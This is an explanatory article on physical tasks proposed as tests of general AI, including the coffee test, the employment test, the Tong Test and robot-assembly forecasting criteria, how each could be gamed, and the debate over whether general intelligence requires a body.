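# Physical Tasks as Milestones Toward General AI: Household Work, Furniture Assembly, Warehouse Picking and Robots Left to Run on Their Own

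## Why physical tasks came to be proposed as tests of general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Most older AI systems did only one job, such as playing chess. There is no agreed test for when a machine has become general, and proposals range from conversation to school exams to making money. Since at least the 2000s, some of the proposed tests have been physical, including making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, assembling flat-pack furniture, picking goods in a warehouse, operating for long periods without help, and getting by in an open city. A physical milestone is a physical task that someone has proposed as a sign of progress toward AGI or of its arrival.

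Physical work was arguably part of the idea of artificial general intelligence from the start. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud about automated military production and operations. Gubrud meant systems usable in "essentially any phase of operations where a human intelligence would otherwise be needed". Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, independently came up with the term in 2001 as the title for a book by Ben Goertzel. The book's definition stressed learning to solve problems that the system did not know about when its makers built it.

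Many later definitions cover only cognitive tasks. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that this wording seems to exclude physical abilities such as locomotion. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) deliberately leaves out motor skills and touch to measure the mind and not the quality of its motors and sensors. The more demanding goal, which includes physical abilities, now has a separate term, physical AGI. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, defines it as a system that can solve unfamiliar real-world problems across many domains about as well as capable humans.

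### Conversation tests and what they left out

The best-known test of machine intelligence has no physical part. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed that an interrogator question a machine and a person through typed messages and try to tell which is which. Turing saw it as an advantage that the game drew a fairly sharp line between physical and intellectual capacities, so a machine would not be marked down for lacking human skin.

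One complaint against the Turing test was that a machine could win it by evasion. According to Scientific American's *The Search for a New Test of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the way to win is to deceive. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, posing as a sarcastic 13-year-old from Odessa, fooled about a third of its judges. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked it how many legs a camel has, it answered "Something between 2 and 4" and changed the subject.

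The same article's second complaint was that Turing's test left out perception and physical action. It described a January 2015 meeting in Austin, Texas, where about 50 researchers discussed replacements for the test. Charles Ortiz, of the speech-recognition company Nuance, proposed one in which a robot would follow instructions to build a structure from a pile of parts, then explain what it had done. Ortiz thought the test essentially impossible to game. The article rated its difficulty "science-fictional", well above the three other tests it described, which used language, images or exam questions.

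Machines have since passed the conversational test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had judges chat for five minutes with a human and a machine at the same time and then say which was the human. When the researchers told the language model GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, judges picked it as the human 73 percent of the time, more often than they picked the real person. The judges were not simply gullible, since they picked ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, only 23 percent of the time. Judges also did no better than guessing in a Finnish test, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), where 36 games ended with 17 correct verdicts, 16 wrong ones and 3 undecided. Five minutes of chat tests only a narrow range of abilities, and a pass now does little to distinguish one leading system from another.

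### Moravec's paradox

The case for physical tests also draws on an old observation, now called Moravec's paradox, about what is hard for machines. Its standard form comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers can fairly easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that a one-year-old's ability to perceive things and move around is hard, perhaps impossible, to build into them.

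*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) recounts that by 1965 programs were proving theorems, solving calculus problems and playing good checkers. In the early 1970s, research groups at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their computers. Even the best programs for controlling the arms took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and many attempts failed. Two decades later, computers at Carnegie Mellon University ranked among the world's top 100 chess players, but a person had to type in the moves. A robot that could find and move the pieces would have been complicated and unreliable.

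Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made large parts of the brain very good at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People are not especially good at it, so they consider it harder than walking across a cluttered room, which almost everyone can do.

Moravec also tried to quantify the gap, starting with the retina, the best-understood large circuit in the human nervous system. Moravec estimated that reproducing its edge and motion detection at full speed would take about a billion computations per second, and in the 1991 essay scaled this up to ten trillion per second for the whole brain. Moravec (2003), in *Robots, After All*, put the whole-brain figure ten times higher and called the extrapolation risky.

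The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested the paradox. A test would take a broad sample of tasks, rate each for difficulty to people and to machines, and plot the two ratings. Researchers instead discuss the tasks they find interesting, which are those where people and machines differ. They pass over tic-tac-toe, which is easy for both, and predicting stock prices, which is hard for both. Leaving out those two groups produces an inverse relation between the ratings, whether or not there is one in the full set. Narayanan's counterexample is computer vision, which people cited as proof of the paradox until deep learning sharply improved object recognition around 2012. Most of the scientific ideas behind that improvement already existed when *Mind Children* came out.

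*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) makes the weaker claim, which seems easier to defend, that a task's difficulty for people is at best a poor guide to its difficulty for machines. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but could not outline each cat in a photograph as well as a person can until the 2010s.

Moravec's own forecast shows that the idea is a poor guide to dates. The 2003 article listed assembling kit furniture among the chores that computers still could not do. It suggested that "universal robots", programmable for almost any simple chore, might arrive by 2020 with computers running at 10,000 million instructions per second. Ordinary computers passed that speed long before 2020, but the robots did not arrive with them, so computing power cannot have been the only thing missing.

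### Robots as a road to intelligence

Some researchers had gone further and treated perception and action as the way to build intelligence. An early landmark was Shakey, a wheeled robot with a television camera that the Stanford Research Institute developed from 1966 to 1972. The project aimed to build a machine that could "function independently in realistic environments". *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984), a collection of the project's reports, shows how much the researchers had to simplify. They decided early that limbs and delicate grasping were irrelevant to their purpose, so Shakey rolled on wheels and moved things by pushing them. They built its world from blocks and wedges painted uniform red, grey or white, with floor tiles that had no visible markings and even lighting that nearly eliminated shadows.

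The software's bottom layer consisted of elementary commands such as "roll" and "tilt". The next layer contained packaged skills such as "push" and "go to", each with its own error correction. A planning program called STRIPS, one layer higher, arranged these skills into a sequence to reach a goal, and another program carried out the plan and monitored it.

Moravec's Stanford Cart, a camera-equipped vehicle, worked in less tidy surroundings and was slower as a result. It crossed cluttered rooms by building a three-dimensional model from its images. *The Stanford Cart and the CMU Rover* (Moravec, 1990) gives its pace as one metre every 10 to 15 minutes, and a 20-metre course took about five hours. Moravec had already called roving vehicles the direct path to human equivalence in *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (1980). His reason was that nearly all natural systems with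 anything like intelligence are large animals that move about.

Rodney Brooks of MIT drew a more radical conclusion and rejected the internal model. His *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991) described robots made of many simple parallel processes, each linking sensing directly to action, with no central planner. One of them, Herbert, wandered the MIT laboratory collecting empty soda cans and kept nothing in memory for more than two seconds. A reply, *Intelligence without Robots*, disputed that AI needed robots and proposed operating systems and databases as cheaper real-world environments for a complete agent.

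### How a present-day robot learns a task

Today's robots draw on both approaches, but training has replaced most of the hand-written skills. A typical robot arm has one or more cameras, often including one on the wrist, and sensors that measure the angle of each joint and sometimes force or touch. Its software must turn this data into motor commands many times a second.

The most direct method is demonstration. A person steers the robot through the task, for instance by moving a second pair of arms that the robot copies, while a computer records the camera images and the movements. Engineers then train a neural network to predict the person's next movements from the images. The weakness of this method is drift, in which a small error puts the gripper somewhere that no demonstration covered, the next prediction is worse, and the errors pile up. Developers counter this with recordings of people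 correcting the robot's mistakes, or by letting the robot practise and rewarding the attempts that work.

Robots can also practice in simulation, where thousands of virtual copies train at once without damaging equipment. Simulated friction, cloth and liquid never exactly match the real ones, so developers randomly vary the simulated conditions, hoping that whatever works across all of them will also work in the real world. This method has worked better for walking and balance than for handling objects.

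Developers pretrain a **robot foundation model** on broad data, then adapt it to particular robots and tasks. The most common kind is the vision-language-action model. It usually starts as a model trained on images and text, which gives it some ability to recognize a mug and interpret an instruction like "put it on the top rack". Developers then train it further on recordings of many tasks, often from several kinds of robot. The model takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs a short sequence of movements, which the robot carries out before the model processes new images.

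For a new job, developers usually still **fine-tune** the model, training it further on demonstrations of that job. In-context learning takes less work because they only give the model examples or notes at the time of the task, without changing its weights. A robot's success is stronger evidence of general ability if it needed little of this preparation for the exact task, room and objects in the test. Researchers use the word *transfer* for success on objects, places, tasks or robot bodies that were not in the training data.

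Robots often use two models for long jobs. A slower one takes the overall instruction, examines the scene and issues steps such as "pick up the blue plate". A faster one turns each step into movement. This division resembles Shakey's, but trained networks replace most of the hand-written layers.

### Counting successes: a robot at the dishwasher

Suppose a robot has to load ten dishes into a dishwasher and close the door, and its makers run 20 attempts. The robot finishes the whole job in 14 attempts and leaves one dish on the counter in each of the other six.

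The **success rate** is the share of attempts in which the robot completes the whole task under stated conditions, here 14 out of 20, or 70 percent. In those same attempts, the robot put away 194 of 200 dishes, so its makers could truthfully advertise 97 percent. Errors compound over a long task. If each dish has an independent 97 percent chance of going in, the robot completes a load of ten about 74 percent of the time and a load of twenty about 54 percent. Twenty attempts is also a small sample. With 14 successes, the robot's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48 to 85 percent.

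Between attempts, somebody has to take the dishes out, put them back on the counter and return the robot to its starting place. This **reset** is ordinary laboratory practice, and it means the robot never has to deal with the mess from its last failed attempt.

An **intervention** is any human help while the robot is working, such as straightening a plate, catching a sliding glass or restarting a stalled program. If a person takes over the controls from another room, the intervention is called **teleoperation**. A teleoperated robot that loads the dishwasher perfectly shows that its hands and motors are good enough, but shows nothing about its software. Many demonstrations are teleoperated, so a video of a robot doing chores needs a label identifying who was in control.

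The strictest condition is unattended operation, in which the robot runs for a stated time with no interventions or resets. In a home, the robot would have to load the dishwasher, empty it and reload it with whatever dishes the family had left in the sink, and keep doing so for the whole period.

### Definition, milestone and benchmark

A *definition* of AGI states what a system must be like to count as AGI, but it need not supply a test and may be vague about borderline cases. OpenAI's founding charter, for example, uses an economic definition, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that this definition leaves open which tasks qualify and how many make up "most".

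A *milestone* is an event that matters because people argue that a machine could hardly manage it without some more general ability. That argument can turn out to be wrong, as it did for chess.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems and follow them over time. For a benchmark to measure progress toward AGI, Burnell and colleagues say the test items should also be kept private, so that no system has seen the answers, and a broad sample of adults should take the same tests under the same conditions.

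Loading a dishwasher can serve any of these purposes. Twenty attempts with a specified set of dishes in one laboratory kitchen would make a small benchmark. Loading whatever is in the sink, in a home the robot has never entered, would be a milestone. Whether a robot that did this was an AGI would depend on the definition. If the definition counts only cognitive tasks, a system that can't do physical tasks might qualify before the robot does.

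## The main proposals and what each one asks of a machine

### The coffee test

The best-known physical milestone is for a robot to enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee there. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, traces it to an interview with Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak that PC World published on July 19, 2007. Wozniak doubted that any robot would ever do it.

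J. Storrs Hall, a scientist and author, turned the remark into a test in October 2009. Hall was at a workshop at the University of Tennessee where researchers were trying to draw up a roadmap to AGI. They wanted tasks that a general intelligence could do and a hand-coded, single-purpose program could not. Hall described the procedure in the Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*:

1. The robot starts at the door of a typical house or apartment. It has to find the bell or knocker, or simply knock.
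2. When the householder answers, the robot explains itself and goes in once invited.
3. It finds the kitchen, then the coffee and the equipment for making it.
4. It makes coffee to the householder's taste.
5. It serves the coffee in some other room.

The householder has agreed to the test but has no other connection with the robot's makers and no special knowledge of AI or robotics. The robot may ask questions, and sometimes must, for example to learn how the person takes their coffee, but nobody may physically help it.

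Hall listed the skills involved, including recognizing objects and gestures ("the coffee's in that cabinet over there"), conversation, planning, and pouring from an unfamiliar pot into an unfamiliar cup. Hall thought the bigger advance would be coordinating these skills without the usual laboratory set-up, because "the robot has to find the problems as well as to solve them."

Hall also considered whether a robot could cheat by carrying a database of every coffeemaker on the market. Kitchens and containers vary so much that programming the movements for each machine would cost too much, and building a coffeemaker into the robot would be far cheaper. Hall concluded that the only economical way to pass was to build a robot that could learn, and that it could then learn other chores too. As a human standard, Hall guessed that a 10-year-old could make coffee in the vast majority of homes after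 a week of demonstrations and practice in different ones.

In the Foresight Institute's *AI: how close are we?*, Hall doubted that any machine at the time, including Willow Garage's PR2 research robot, could come close to passing, and expected robots to become usable in about a decade and skillful in the decade after that.

The wording has changed as people have repeated it. Hall called the test a *pons asinorum* for AGI with a body, after the Latin name for an early theorem in Euclid that weak students could not get past. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), the article that came out of the workshop, described it as the equivalent of a Turing test and stated Hall's guess about 10-year-olds as a fact. It also required "local" supplies and equipment, a useful addition that stops a robot from bringing its own coffeemaker.

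Their sample tasks make the test much harder. The robot has to avoid bumping into pets and respond sensibly if it has knocked on the wrong door, nobody is home or it isn't welcome. It also has to cope with incomplete equipment, for instance by knowing that a drip pot works without its top but a percolator does not.

Other versions are easier. MIRI quotes one from Ben Goertzel, one of the workshop's organizers, and colleagues, in which the robot goes into an average American house and works out how to make coffee. It omits Hall's requirements about the doorstep, the householder's taste and serving in another room. According to Assembly Magazine, Wozniak later issued a challenge for a robot that could walk into his own house in Silicon Valley and brew a perfect cup. A team could study that one house for months, so this challenge tests far less than Hall's procedure does. Because the versions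 differ, a claim that a robot has passed "the coffee test" is unclear unless it specifies the version.

### Jobs as the measure

Nils Nilsson, who had worked on the robot Shakey, proposed a much larger test in 2005. He wanted to replace the Turing test with an "employment test", in which AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. The fraction of these jobs that machines can do acceptably would measure progress. Hall quoted the proposal at length in the Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* and pointed out that one of Nilsson's jobs, "maid and housekeeping cleaner", already includes making coffee in strangers' homes.

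Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that the test was far too difficult. He replied by asking what else human-level AI could mean, since humans do everything the test requires.

MIRI notes that Nilsson changed the rule partway through the article, from jobs that machines do to jobs that machines could do, partly because many jobs disappear, as making buggy whips did. Employment statistics can't show whether a machine meets the new rule, so somebody has to test the machines. MIRI suggests a fixed list of economically important jobs with a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving tests for a US commercial driver's license. Probably no single person could pass them all, but MIRI thinks the requirement may still be fair because a system that learns quickly and never sleeps could train for each job in turn.

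How much physical work the employment test demands depends on the list of jobs and the threshold for passing. Nilsson (2008), in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, showed students a sample of 22 jobs from a list of more than 1,500. Eight are plainly manual, including roofer's helper, dishwasher, small engine repairer and hand packer. Software with no body could in principle do the other 14, or 64 percent, which would pass a test that required "most" jobs. But four of those 14 (library assistant, tour guide, security guard and retail salesperson) normally involve being on the premises. If they are excluded, the share falls to 45 percent and the software would fail the test.

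Some forecasters set the bar for AGI at more than 90 percent of the jobs that existed in 2025. Judging by Nilsson's sample, no software without a body could reach it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which describes that threshold, gives job-based definitions of AGI only partial credit for covering many domains, because whoever applies the definition chooses the occupations. It also objects that economic value is not a cognitive property. For example, a robot could fail to replace cleaners because it was too expensive, which would reveal little about its intelligence.

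*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) criticizes the phrase "economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter for assuming that other kinds of work are less valuable. Nilsson's test is also limited to paid work. It includes cleaning a stranger's house because that is on its list of jobs, although most people who clean a house are unpaid.

In 2023, Suzanne Gildert and Geordie Rose, the founders of the humanoid-robot company Sanctuary AI, proposed a work-based score to measure humanlike intelligence in humanoid robots. They called it g+, after *g*, the psychologists' symbol for general intelligence. It draws on the 52 work abilities in O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, so it rates the abilities that jobs require rather than just counting jobs.

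O\*NET sorts those abilities into cognitive, physical, psychomotor (roughly, controlled movement) and sensory, but the categories are not clear-cut. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) rates how closely each ability relates to 16 robot capabilities, on a scale from 0 to 16. The highest score, 11.75, goes to spatial orientation (knowing where you are and where other objects are), which O\*NET classifies as cognitive. Deductive reasoning, also cognitive, scores 5.75.

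Rating abilities gives a robot credit for progress before it can do a whole job. But a robot could score well on vision, grip and planning separately and still be unable to combine them, and Hall considered combining them the main difficulty.

### The roadmap's other scenarios

Adams and colleagues presented the coffee test as one of several milestones. They say there are seven scenarios but describe six. Their chart also includes Nilsson's employment test as the end point, full human-level AGI.

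In the video-game scenario, a system has to learn games that its developers have never seen, using only the picture, the sound and the controller. In another, it works through the grade-school reading curriculum and takes the same assessments as children. In a third, it retells a story as a film sequence or describes a film in words. In a fourth, it appears in a real high school class as a character on a big screen. Hidden staff may recognize speech and gestures for it, and the students are not supposed to know.

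Of the six, only the coffee test and the preschool can involve a robot, and the preschool also has a virtual version. The preschool would have areas for blocks, ball play and other activities. In one sample task, a teacher moves the robot's body into a pose, and the robot has to stand up normally and then return to the pose. In a sample task for the virtual version, the AI has to learn to build a block structure, such as a pyramid, faster when verbal instruction is added to imitation and rewards.

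The article is more useful on what would make any such test convincing. It warns against the "big switch statement", a program that only picks among many narrow programs, each written for one item on the list. To avoid this, it proposes a few dozen related tasks, each fairly broad, in a setting that nobody has specified in advance, such as an arbitrary preschool. The system should also take on new tasks without reprogramming, and any change to its structure should come from the system itself. On a strict reading, a present-day robot fails that requirement if its developers fine-tune it for each new job.

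The article also offers a rough scale based on 14 areas of competence, such as perception, memory and social interaction. Good performance in several scenarios, on tasks covering 25 percent of these areas, would be interesting progress. Covering 50 percent would be very substantial progress, and at 90 percent a team could fairly claim to have almost reached general AI. The percentages are a judgment, and the article describes its list of competences as intuitive.

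### The Tong Test

Peng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *The Tong Test*, reject fixed lists of tasks. ("Tong" is the sound of the Chinese character for "general".) They argue that if completing 100 tasks does not make a system general, completing 101 will not either. They propose a simulated world of rooms, objects and people that can generate tasks without limit. Each task has a starting condition and a target condition, such as a cup that is empty at the start and full of water at the end. Any arrangement of the room that meets the starting condition will do, so the system never has to face exactly the same scene twice.

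They also want to see what a system does when nobody has given it a task. A tester might leave a cup near the edge of a table and watch whether the AI moves it somewhere safer. They ask whether a household AI would ignore a crying baby because nobody had trained it to respond to one, or hand sharp scissors to a small child who asked for them.

The scoring has five levels for each of five abilities: vision, language, cognition and reasoning, motor skills, and learning. It also has five levels of values, from survival needs through emotional and social values to the good of the group. Peng and colleagues based the ability levels partly on milestones in infant development. Cleaning a table might require level 2 vision, level 3 motor skills and reasoning, and level 2 values. A system's level in each dimension is that of the hardest task it can complete, and the result is a profile of six numbers.

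This is a proposal with some supporting software, and several choices in it would affect what a score means. Testers would have to choose a finite sample from infinitely many possible tasks. The proposal sets a system's level by the hardest task it completes, but leaves open how often the system must succeed. The oddest feature is an adapter that uses models built into the test platform to supply an ability the system lacks. A language model with no motor skills could then pick up a cup, but the result would partly reflect the platform's abilities.

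The article aligns itself with the embodied Turing test, which compares artificial animals with living ones. The Tong Test covers much more of human social life, but it measures movement only in simulation. A high motor score in a virtual kitchen would not show that a robot could handle a real cup that is wet or heavier than it looks.

### A messy house, a strange kitchen and a model car

Jim Fan, a robotics researcher at Nvidia, described a "Physical Turing Test" in a 2025 talk. A machine must clean up a home left messy by a party and prepare a candlelit dinner. It passes if the resident comes home and cannot tell whether a person or a machine did the work.

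Fan's test combines long chores, an untidy home and a demanding customer, and anyone can understand it. Turing's judge could question the two players and compare them side by side, but Fan's householder sees only the finished job. A wiped table looks much the same whoever wiped it, so most of the difficulty lies in doing everything to a human standard rather than in passing for human. The householder also can't tell whether a remote operator steered the robot, or how many times somebody restarted it.

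Bets and forecasting questions need firmer wording, since somebody has to decide who won. In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet against AGI by 2029 and listed five things he expected AI to be unable to do. One was to work as "a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen", which he presented as an extension of Wozniak's coffee test. Cooking is much harder than making coffee, because it involves heat, knives, timing and judging when food is done. "Arbitrary" seems to rule out a kitchen that the team has chosen. "Competent" is vaguer, since it could describe a short-order cook or a restaurant chef, who do very different jobs.

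The cooking task is also optional, because Musk would win if AI managed any three of the five tasks. The other four concern films, novels, computer code and mathematical proofs, so software with no body could win the bet.

A long-running question on the forecasting site Metaculus asks when the first general AI system will arrive. To qualify, a system must meet all four of the question's conditions. Three cover conversation, exam-style knowledge and programming. The fourth, a physical task, is to assemble a one-eighth-scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people.

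The task seems similar to the flat-pack furniture test, with smaller parts. But one successful demonstration is enough, and the system may use whatever robot hands suit the job. A team could practice on the same kit for a year and publish only the attempt that succeeded. The question's main safeguard is that one unified system must meet all four conditions. For instance, it should be able to report on its progress and name the parts as it builds, which is meant to exclude a bundle of specialized programs.

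### The proposals side by side

The table leaves out the Humanoid Olympic Games, a set of household challenges for robots, and the roadmap's other scenarios, most of which do not need a robot.

| Proposal | What the machine knows beforehand | How new the place is | How long it lasts | Who judges | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee test (Hall's version) | Any general training, including a database of coffeemakers | A home whose owner has no link with the team | One serving of coffee, no time limit | Nobody named; the householder's taste matters | Coffee to taste, served in another room, with no physical help |
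| Employment test | Any training | Depends on the job | Depends on the job | Left open; MIRI suggests vocational exams | No fixed mark; the score is the fraction of jobs machines could do |
| g+ | Any training | Depends on the tasks used | Depends on the tasks used | The testers | No single pass; a score built on work abilities |
| Tong Test | Any training, but not the exact scene | A newly generated virtual scene | Depends on the task | Test software, with people taking part in some scenes | A level from 1 to 5 in each of six dimensions |
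| Physical Turing Test | Not specified | The householder's own home | Roughly the time it takes to clean up and cook | The householder, from the result | The householder cannot tell whether a person or a machine did it |
| Marcus's cook | Any training | An arbitrary kitchen | Not specified | Left open | Competent work as a cook; one of five criteria, of which three suffice |
| Metaculus's model car | Instructions for people; practice on the same kit is possible | Any place the team likes | One assembly | The site's administrators | One satisfactory assembly, plus three nonphysical conditions |

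Marcus's cook has the most demanding place and the vaguest standard. The model car has the clearest result and the least novelty.

### Rohrer's seven criteria

Brandon Rohrer of Sandia National Laboratories proposed a way to judge such tests at about the time of the Tennessee workshop. According to Rohrer, in *What we might look for in an AGI benchmark*, a good benchmark has seven properties:

- *Fitness*: success solves the problem that researchers care about. Counting workplace injuries fails as a measure of a company, because the easiest way to score perfectly is for nobody to work.
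- *Breadth*: success requires solving many kinds of problem.
- *Specificity*: the result is a number, or several.
- *Low cost*: testing does not use up too much time, money or anything else scarce.
- *Simplicity*: someone with a high school education can understand an accurate short description.
- *Range*: the benchmark gives meaningful results for both primitive and advanced systems.
- *Task focus*: it scores what a system does and not the method it uses.

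The coffee test does very well on simplicity and task focus but badly on specificity and range, because a robot that cannot find the doorbell gets the same failing result as one that spills the last cup. Rohrer made the same complaint about the Turing test and suggested grading machines against people of different ages. Hall's 10-year-old could start such a scale. Testers could also report the share of homes in which the robot succeeds.

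Every attempt needs a new household, which adds to the cost of testing. To be 95 percent confident that a robot succeeds in more than 90 percent of homes, testers would need to see it succeed in 29 randomly chosen homes in a row. If it failed in one, they would have to visit more. A company could afford this, but it is much more work than filming one good visit.

The coffee test is in between on breadth, since it sets one task that needs many skills. Its suitability as a milestone depends almost entirely on Hall's argument that learning is the only economical way to pass. That argument was reasonable for a product but is weaker for a publicity demonstration, where a company might be willing to spend a lot of money to make one cup of coffee.

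Unlike the coffee test, the Tong Test covers many kinds of task, returns six numbers and should be able to tell weak systems apart, because its levels start from infant development. Peng and colleagues chose a virtual world partly to control costs, though they still need servers, a physics simulator and human participants in virtual-reality headsets. The test scores far worse on simplicity than on any other criterion. Its task focus suffers because it is hard to tell whether the score reflects the adapter or the system being tested. Its fitness depends on how closely a simulated hand resembles a real one.

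Rohrer also warned that researchers may favor benchmarks that their own systems are likely to excel at. The warning applies fairly directly to g+, which came from a robot company that used it to score its own robots.

### Where a narrow machine could pass

Hall's procedure has gaps that seem easy to miss because the scene is so familiar. Hall banned physical help but did not mention remote control, so a person could arguably steer the robot from another building without breaking a rule. Hall also set no limit on questions, so a patient householder could do most of the thinking for the robot by directing it to the left-hand cabinet, then to the blue tin, then to the top button.

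The choice of home also matters. Many kitchens have a pod machine, which makes coffee after someone fills the tank, inserts a capsule and presses a button. A robot that had practiced only with pod machines could pass in a "typical" house but be unable to use a stovetop pot. A company could also now train one model on coffee-making in thousands of kitchens. That model might pass Hall's test without cheating, in homes it had never seen, and still be unable to wash the cup. Hall assumed that a machine able to learn coffee-making could also learn other chores, but the test doesn't check this.

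The employment test has a different gap because it doesn't require a single system to do all the jobs. Nilsson argued for general-purpose systems that can learn new jobs but worded the test in terms of "AI programs" and "machines", so a thousand programs that each do one job would earn the same fraction as one system that does all thousand. Requiring a single system would fix that. The fraction also depends on whether it counts job titles or workers. If it counts job titles, replacing geographers adds as much as replacing retail salespeople, though far more people work in shops.

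A few extra rules could also close most of the gaps in the coffee test. An independent person would draw the homes at random and report every attempt. The developers would freeze the software before the first visit and have no contact with the robot until the last visit was over. The householder could say where things are and how they like their coffee, but not how to make it. After serving the coffee, the robot would have to do one more chore, which the householder would choose on the spot.

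## Whether general intelligence requires a body

Most of the tests in the last section are based on the assumption that a generally intelligent machine should be able to do physical tasks. Many researchers disagree, and some define AGI so that a machine could qualify without doing any.

People who think a body matters tend to rely on one of two arguments. The necessity argument is that a mind needs a body to understand the physical world. The evidence argument is that a machine has to perform physical tasks before people should be persuaded that it is generally intelligent. Someone could accept one and reject the other. For example, they could think that an AGI could exist entirely in a data center, but that nobody should believe it was an AGI until it had run a robot.

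Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, make both arguments. They define AGI as an autonomous machine that equals or surpasses human abilities in general-purpose learning and reasoning across a wide range of tasks and environments. They define embodiment as engaging with a physical or virtual environment through sensing and moving.

### The necessity argument

In Tan and Jaiswal's terms, the argument runs roughly as follows:

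1. When people talk about AGI, they mean a machine that can cope with the human world, including gravity and glass cups that break.
2. Even abstract planning depends on understanding that world. A system can't plan a feasible route unless it knows what makes a route feasible, such as the overhead clearance and the weight the floor can bear.
3. Language supplies only part of this understanding. A sentence is one interpretation of reality, and it leaves a lot out. "Pork belly can be eaten" assumes that somebody has cooked it and that the eater's religion allows it. A list of all the exceptions would be too long to use.
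4. The rest has to come from experience. Any explanation of why a banana is ripe enough to eat ultimately falls back on other people having eaten bananas of a similar shade without harm.
5. General intelligence therefore cannot emerge without embodiment.

Tan and Jaiswal accept that AI without a body has already matched people at particular intellectual skills, so their claim is about the full set of those skills. They also anticipate the objection that avoiding obstacles and controlling motors belong to robotics rather than to AGI. They answer that the same reasoning would let one strip away vision and language too, until only abstract planning was left, and that decades of early AI research showed that such abstractions remove much of what makes the problem hard.

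This seems a fair reply, because any line between "real" intelligence and mere skill needs a reason for falling where it does.

They also make a simpler argument, that an AGI unable to act in the real world would be much less useful, since general-purpose robots are probably the most common reason for interest in AGI. Efimov, Dubrovsky and Matveev (2021), in *Walking Through the Turing Wall*, similarly argue that machines must learn to act in physical reality to become reliable assistants. But a system can be intelligent without being very useful for a given job.

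The weakest step in the argument that intelligence requires a body is the move from "language leaves things out" to "only acting can fill the gap". Watching someone drop a glass can also teach things that reading about it does not. The argument was aimed at language models, and it is weaker against models that also learn from images, sound and video.

Two of the examples also work against the conclusion. Other people ate the bananas, so the knowledge required somebody's body but not the learner's own. People usually read overhead clearance and floor loading off signs and engineers' drawings. Grip and balance would be better examples because both are hard to put into words.

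Some philosophers reject the broader claim that all thought depends on the senses. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) argues that "pure thinkers", beings that think without any sensory capacities, are possible. On this view, a pure thinker's thoughts get their meaning from the inferences that connect them and can still be true or false of the world. If Chalmers is right, a machine's lack of senses does not prove that it lacks thought. But a pure thinker might be excellent at logic without understanding how coffee pours, so the narrower claim about physical understanding could still be true.

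The Google DeepMind paper *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) leaves open whether general intelligence requires a body. According to the paper, a system may need a body to build the world knowledge that some cognitive tasks require, in which case embodiment may be critical to some *paths* toward AGI.

That would be a fact about training. Developers could train a model on the experience of thousands of robots and then run it in a data center, where it would keep what the robots had learned but have no body. The training could even take place in simulation, since Tan and Jaiswal also count virtual environments. So even if the necessity argument succeeds, it does not follow that an AGI must be able to make coffee.

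### The evidence argument

Tan and Jaiswal's other argument doesn't depend on how a machine learns:

1. There is no agreed test for AGI, and definitions use vague phrases such as "diverse tasks". Whether a machine qualifies is a subjective judgment, so recognition will probably require a consensus among some number of leading thinkers.
2. Superhuman performance at difficult intellectual tasks such as chess has not produced that consensus. Neither have good results on exams in many subjects.
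3. Text-based tests of common sense would persuade some people, but a written question simplifies the situation it describes.
4. The real world is unpredictable, uncontrollable and unrepeatable, and it requires responses in real time. To learn and perform a broad range of tasks there over a long period, a system would have to combine all its abilities.
5. Success of this kind would therefore be the most convincing demonstration of AGI, and a "truer and more definitive reflection" of it.

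They compare language models with children, who know far less but cope with the real world without anyone having to reboot, retrain or redesign them. Most people would agree that an average child has general intelligence, or will grow into an adult who does.

The last step combines a claim about persuasion with a claim about truth. A robot isn't a better measure just because researchers would find it more convincing, since a good video can also persuade people.

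The argument also works by elimination but omits some alternatives. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes one that Legg proposed. An AI system would first have to pass a comprehensive suite of typical human cognitive tasks. Teams with access to every detail of the system would then search for weak points, and the system would qualify if they found none after months of trying.

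*How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) describes another test, the "Turing-AGI Test." A judge designs a work assignment lasting several days, and either an AI system or a skilled professional does it entirely through a computer with a web browser and video calls. The assignment can be unpredictable, hard to repeat and full of real-time demands without involving a robot. Tan and Jaiswal value the physical world largely for its open-endedness, which a good test of office work could share.

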